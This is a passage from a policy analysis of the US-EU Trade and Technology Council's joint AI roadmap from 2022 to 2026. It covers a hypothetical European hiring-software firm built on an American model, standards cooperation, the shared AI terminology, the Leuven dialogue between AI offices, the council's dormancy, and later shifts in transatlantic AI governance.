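This was a marked change from February 2022, when Engler had cited the agencies' initiatives as evidence that the US was moving towards the EU. He still thought some agencies were making progress, and that on hiring and similar decisions they were ahead of many European ones. But he now emphasised their limited powers more, since no agency in any sector could enforce all the principles in the AI Bill of Rights. Under the AI Act, by contrast, European regulators would be able to investigate companies and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of annual global turnover.

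Engler thought some regulatory differences would do more harm than others. American manufacturers already met stricter European safety rules for many physical products, and he expected them to do the same for products containing AI. Hiring models were often tailored to a country and its language, so separate rules would cause less immediate harm than for a product that was identical everywhere. He was more worried about online platforms, which connect users across borders and are harder to run under several sets of rules.

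### A European firm with an American model

Engler's example of a harder case is a European firm that wants to sell software for assessing job applicants' cover letters. The firm fine-tunes an American company's large language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as letters that recruiters have already rated. The firm's software sends text to the American company and gets an answer back through an application programming interface (API), and the firm never receives the model itself.

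Because the software helps decide who gets a job, it would be a high-risk system under the draft AI Act. The European firm would have to meet the requirements for such systems, which included robustness. The firm would also have to complete a conformity assessment and register the system in a public EU database.

Several of the roadmap's activities would help the firm. It could test for bias over the API by submitting pairs of letters that differed only in one detail, such as a reference to a disability, and comparing the scores. The test would be worthwhile because researchers at Google, cited in the White House study, found that several language models penalised even positive statements about people with mental illness. The hub could provide a metric for the difference in scores, and an agreed test method would save the firm from inventing its own. Shared definitions would make the American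 supplier's documents on bias and robustness easier to use in the firm's own paperwork. The firm could also use the tracker to learn about failures in similar hiring tools.

Engler points out that robustness and explainability may also be much harder to ensure when a firm has only remote access to someone else's model. The firm can see that a letter received a low score but may be unable to find out why without information about the model's training or internal workings. If the supplier changes the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. The roadmap does not oblige the supplier to share information or give notice of changes, and the two sides had explicitly left open who is responsible for assessing risk.

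EU lawmakers were already considering duties for general-purpose models, which Engler thought might include passing information to business customers. Science|Business reported that the US had warned the EU against putting too much responsibility on the suppliers of such models. The firm's most serious difficulty therefore depended on a dispute over the AI Act that the roadmap did not address.

If the firm also sold the same software in the US, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could enforce the ban on discrimination and require an alternative without AI for applicants with disabilities. The firm could reuse some of its test results, but the roadmap did not guarantee that an assessment for one side would satisfy the other.

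### Standards and the limits of a voluntary agreement

Omaar called the roadmap a "solid effort" in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, written for the Center for Data Innovation in the week of the ministerial meeting. She thought its work on standards would be the "key litmus test" of whether the council could deliver meaningful cooperation. In her reading, the two sides were trying to make their policies interoperable, not identical, so the continuing differences between their laws were not a failure. But she doubted the EU's good faith on standards, because it had excluded experts from foreign firms that had long contributed to European standard-setting.

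Standards were a reasonable test because they could give the roadmap's work legal weight. If European and American experts helped ISO and IEC write a good standard for measuring bias, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, which have cooperation agreements with ISO and IEC, could adopt it. If the Commission then recognised it under the AI Act, a company that followed it would be presumed to meet the matching requirement. Engler also saw this opportunity, noting that the Commission expected to draw on ISO and IEC standards. However, he feared that the Europeans would make many decisions before American regulators could take part, since the AI Act needed many standards quickly. Some of these regulators, such as those for consumer finance and employment, might never have worked closely with standards bodies.

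Jeanmaire (2023), writing at Oxford, judged in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* that the council's impact was "ultimately limited by its non-binding nature", and did not expect it to bring the two sides' regulations together quickly. Still, she called the December meeting pivotal for AI. She argued that the lack of binding commitments made negotiation easier, and that progress on AI was possible partly because more contentious subjects were largely off the agenda. She also criticised the process for lacking transparency and warned that reliable technical standards for AI would be hard to write. Her view of the council's limits is convincing for questions that only a law or a contract could settle, such as the American supplier's duties, but less so for standards, where a voluntary agreement could affect how companies comply with a binding law.

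Kerry was more positive about voluntary measures in Brookings' *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (February 2023). Writing about the NIST framework and the AI Bill of Rights, not the roadmap, he suggested that their lack of legal force "could be considered a feature, not a drawback". Organisations of any size could adapt a voluntary framework to their needs, and NIST could revise it more easily than a legislature could amend a law. His best evidence was NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework. He credited it with large effects, most of which came through voluntary adoption by companies and foreign governments, and thought it had also helped build the consensus needed for legislation.

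NIST's 2020 privacy framework had much less influence. Kerry thought this was because it came after the GDPR and a Californian privacy law, when companies had already built their compliance programmes. He thought the AI framework was early enough to avoid this problem. The roadmap had less time to influence European standards, because the Commission had drafted its request for them in May 2022, about seven months before the council set out its plan for expert groups.

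## What was delivered and how the forum's focus moved, 2023 to 2026

In the April 2023 paper, Engler called the roadmap's activities sensible first steps and listed what each side should do next. Over the following year, the EU and the US finished one part of the roadmap, a shared vocabulary, and started a dialogue between their new AI offices. Then the council's ministers stopped meeting. The forum had already turned most of its attention to other bodies.

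### Engler's recommendations

In his paper for Brookings, Engler argued that the White House should make federal agencies write their overdue plans for regulating AI. The White House could then use the plans to see where American policy would conflict with other countries' laws, especially the EU's. He added that the plans could show which agencies needed more staff, subpoena powers or new authority from Congress. An agency that cannot demand a company's records, for example, will struggle to find out whether the company's hiring software discriminates.

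Engler asked the EU for more flexibility in applying the AI Act to different sectors. A requirement for accuracy means something different for credit scoring than for software that marks exams, and an American agency could more easily align with rules written for its own field. However, national regulators might then apply the same duty differently within the EU, so he suggested that they could share the decisions with the Commission. He also warned against a general standard of accuracy or robustness for general-purpose models, which he thought would make little sense.

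Until the US had its own law on online platforms, Engler wanted the EU and the US to jointly document recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, and to include them in their work on the roadmap. He also wanted American researchers to join the platform studies that the EU's Digital Services Act would make possible. In return, the US could let Europeans use its planned public computing resource for AI research.

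His highest priority for joint work was direct exchange between regulators in the same sector, such as hiring or finance. He also wanted the EU to open its standards work to foreign experts and the public, make the finished standards free, and publish results from its audit pilots and sandboxes. He proposed a joint plan to encourage AI assurance (services that test and audit AI systems) and pointed to the United Kingdom's strategy as a model.

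The council itself could act on the documentation of recommender systems, contacts between regulators, and standards.

### A shared vocabulary

The council's experts published their first list of AI terms at the fourth ministerial meeting, on 31 May 2023. The list defined 65 terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. For many of them, the experts compared a European and an American definition and then agreed on a joint one.

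The entry for "reliability" shows why this was useful. Under the European definition, a reliable system behaves as expected even with new inputs. The American definition was the closeness of an initial estimate to later ones, so a model that makes the same mistake every time could be reliable in the American sense but not in the European one. The experts chose the European definition. For "trustworthy AI" they kept both, so the entry opens with the EU's three requirements (lawful, ethical and robust) and continues with NIST's list of characteristics.

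The experts left out words that lawmakers were still defining and did not aim for "complete harmonisation". An annex to the first edition, published by the European Commission, lists 41 pending terms, including "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "incident", "provider" and "foundation models". Leaving these out avoided interfering with the negotiations on the AI Act, but it meant that a vocabulary for risk-based regulation did not define risk. The vocabulary also did little to clarify who has to assess a system, since "provider", "developer" and "user" were all pending.

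A second edition followed in April 2024, after a four-week call for comments that drew 34 contributions. The experts amended 24 terms and added 13, four of which came from the pending list: "AI system", "training data", "deepfake" and the life cycle of an AI system. They took their definition of an AI system from the OECD and their definition of a deepfake from the AI Act. The OECD definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The forum's 2021 report had recommended a definition like this one, which does not depend on any particular technique. "Risk", "harm" and "incident" were still missing.

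The experts also changed their definition of bias. In 2023 they defined AI bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. In the second edition, they defined bias as any differential treatment of groups and gave "harmful bias" its own entry. Under the new definition, a hiring test that gives applicants with dyslexia more time would be biased, but not harmfully. A developer who measures only differences between groups would still have to judge which ones are harmful.

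No one had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus" on them. This is weak evidence, because people may have had no view on a term or no time to comment.

The European Commission names six experts behind the second edition, including Renda, for CEPS, and Tabassi, then still at NIST. Two other CEPS staff members supported the work. Renda and Tabassi are now two of the forum's three co-leaders, so any praise they give this edition, the roadmap's clearest result, is partly a judgement on their own work. No public document links a particular definition to the forum's discussions.

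### The Leuven agreement

The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. The meeting's main new result on AI was an agreement between two recently created offices, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The European office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The US institute, part of NIST, worked on testing and guidance but could not impose rules on companies. According to the joint statement published by the White House, the two offices committed to a dialogue on subjects such as benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. Vestager described a broader purpose to reporters, including "how to understand and interpret regulatory approaches in both jurisdictions", according to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend.

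The first session, in Washington on 11 July 2024, focused on watermarking AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for social benefit, particularly weather modelling, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*. Watermarking was the topic closest to product rules, since the AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. The two offices said they wanted to explore and promote good watermarking tools, but announced no common test or standard.

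The Leuven dialogue came close to the exchange between regulators that Engler had wanted, but only one of the two offices was a regulator, and it was not responsible for hiring, credit or medical devices. On platforms, the two sides published a status report on researchers' access to data and held a workshop. These addressed the research part of his proposal, but the two sides did not announce any joint documentation of recommender systems.

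The EU and the US had even less to show on AI standards, which Omaar had called the key test of the council. The standards successes they named in Leuven were in charging systems for heavy vehicles, plastics recycling and 3D printing. They continued to exchange information on standards for new technologies, but named no AI standard that had come out of their cooperation.

Some of the testing work moved to a larger group, the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A European Commission preview describes a prototype for joint testing of foundation models and a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, which the EU AI Office had coordinated with the UK. These plans resembled the roadmap's aim of compatible evaluations but covered the most advanced models, not products such as recruitment software.

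### The hub and the risk tracker

In the roadmap, the two sides had also promised a shared hub of metrics and a tracker of AI risks. In Leuven 16 months later, they still wrote of "making progress with the implementation" of the roadmap. They announced the updated vocabulary but neither the hub nor the tracker, and there is no public sign that either opened.

There is no official explanation either. Engler had expected the hub to draw on an existing catalogue of AI tools and metrics from the OECD and NIST, so a separate transatlantic collection may have seemed unnecessary. The tracker had a more basic problem, because the two sides had not agreed on what counted as an incident or a harm.

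NIST now runs something similar to the hub on its own, a free online catalogue of metrics and test methods called the AI Metrology Center. Each entry has a short definition and references, and often links to software. Anyone can propose an entry, and reviewers discuss it in public. One method, "counterfactual fairness prompting", is the kind of paired test that would suit the cover-letter software in Engler's example.

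However, NIST organises the catalogue by the characteristics in its own risk management framework rather than by the requirements of the AI Act. The introduction mentions neither the EU nor the TTC, and NIST does not endorse the methods listed. A European firm can find a test there but has no assurance that a European regulator would accept the result. Terminology has also diverged. In parts of the page NIST now writes "SI" for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, although NIST experts had helped to agree a joint definition of an "AI system" two years earlier.

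### The council after Leuven

Blinken called the Leuven meeting the "capstone" of the TTC. The two sides promised to spend the rest of 2024 asking businesses, unions and others about the council's future. Senior officials met on 16 September 2024 to review the council's work, in what appears to be its last publicly recorded meeting. According to the European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024), they stressed the importance of continued collaboration on AI but announced no new AI project.

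The council's schedule called for another ministerial meeting in late 2024 or early 2025, but it did not take place. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) in March 2025, discussed why. PISM thought the new US administration was unlikely to take the time to abolish a body with so little public visibility, and would more probably ignore its meetings until the council ceased to exist in practice. PISM also saw some chance of cooperation, since the new European Commission was becoming more interested in innovation and less in regulation.

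The first prediction has proved more accurate. By May 2025, the council was "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite 'Dormant' TTC* (2025), a report on a paper by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. The change of president only partly explains this. The council had held no ministerial meeting in the last nine months of Biden's term, and its AI work had no treaty, budget or permanent staff to sustain it through a change of government.

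Trade talks continued without the council. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least US$40 billion of American AI chips and to work with the US on security requirements to stop the technology leaking to "destinations of concern". These commitments concern the supply and control of hardware and do not help a company that wants to use one set of tests in both markets.

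### Rules and access in 2026

By the summer of 2026, American policy was explicitly voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. It rules out any mandatory licence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the forum, reports that the order gives NIST only a consultative role and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, still has agreements to test models from five large developers, but according to the briefing it was unclear whether these tests would connect with the new framework. NIST, the EU's main technical partner in the roadmap, had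 thus lost influence over the most prominent federal programme for advanced AI.

The EU kept the AI Act but postponed its central part, the duties for high-risk systems. It finalised a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delays these duties by 16 months. For uses such as recruitment, they now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

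In late 2026, the European firm with the cover-letter software still does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. This narrows the practical difference from the US for now, but the firm must still prepare for duties that have no US federal equivalent. The delay also gives the standards committees more time. The first standard from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC was approved only recently, so American regulators still have a chance to take part in the standards work, but the council that might have encouraged them to do so no longer meets.

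European leaders were also worried about access to American models. In June 2026 the US authorities forced Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit in Évian that the EU and the US "need to be strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). The firm in Engler's example depends on an American model, so it could now lose its product because of a US security decision, even if it had tested thoroughly for bias.

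That same month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Like the TTC's agreements, its founding declaration is not binding, but it mainly concerns economic security rather than the compatibility of AI rules. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) suggests that by November there was friction over American plans for such cooperation.

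The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has played down the regulatory gap between the EU and the US. In Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), she pointed out that American courts also police technology companies. Lawsuits can punish companies for some of the same harms, but they do not replace the checks that the AI Act requires before sale.

### The forum's changing agenda

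In a 2023 paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, Meltzer treated the TTC and the G7 as reinforcing each other. That year, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The council's next two meetings supported his view. The European Commission's list of results (2024) includes an endorsement of the G7 code at the January 2024 ministerial meeting, and in Leuven the two sides encouraged developers to apply it. The EU and the US could use the council to back a text that also covered Canada, Japan and the UK.

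The forum's dialogues had already moved in that direction. In June 2023 participants discussed transatlantic cooperation on international standards as one item alongside the Indo-Pacific and a Brazilian AI bill. In October they ranked the areas where countries most needed to cooperate and heard a presentation on the Hiroshima process. A session in February 2024 covered AI strategies in Africa.

On 9 May 2024, a month after the Leuven meeting, the forum's leaders presented a "recipe for global governance". They compared a new international body with a networked approach that would build on existing institutions step by step. The participants then discussed AI safety institutes. Brookings's short summary does not mention the agreement between the EU and US offices, although it was a recent example of cooperation between such bodies.

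The 24th dialogue was also about the institutes. Brookings dates it 15 November 2025, but the year is almost certainly 2024. The entry is listed between dialogues of October 2024 and February 2025, and according to its summary, the discussion took place before the institutes' first network meeting in San Francisco.

In May 2025 the forum discussed the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which companies describe how they apply the G7 code. In July it discussed sovereign AI, meaning a country's efforts to control its own models, data and computing power. Renda had called for a more self-reliant European technology stack in 2022, and the subject had now become a topic for all seven governments. The next dialogues covered data centres' energy demand and the uneven spread of AI through the economy.

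The G7 has been only a partly dependable substitute for the council. It updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. At the forum's dialogue on 23 July 2026, several participants doubted the value of Pax Silica because it had no public framework or roadmap. Some warned that Pax Silica and China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to, could deepen the division of AI governance into two camps.

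Participants at the same meeting returned to parts of the roadmap's agenda. They generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond the safety institutes, an idea similar to Engler's assurance market. They also discussed how differences in AI incident reporting could prevent useful comparisons between jurisdictions. New York and California had coordinated on a definition of an AI incident, a term the TTC's experts had left pending. Tanner and colleagues do not link these points to the council.

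### An unexplained shift

None of the forum's leaders has publicly explained the move away from the TTC, which is visible only in the agenda. The council last appears in the December 2022 summary and is not named in the 13 that follow, up to March 2026. Tanner and colleagues, who include all three current co-leaders, do not mention it in August 2026 either. The summaries are only a few sentences long, so they may omit discussions of the council.

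The council's decline is at most part of the reason, because the council held three more ministerial meetings after that last mention. The spread of generative AI is a more likely cause, since it led the G7, the UN and the new safety institutes to start their own work within about a year. The forum's membership may also have mattered. Five of its seven members take part in the G7, but only the EU and the US belonged to the TTC, so Australian and Singaporean officials had little reason to devote a dialogue to the TTC's expert groups.
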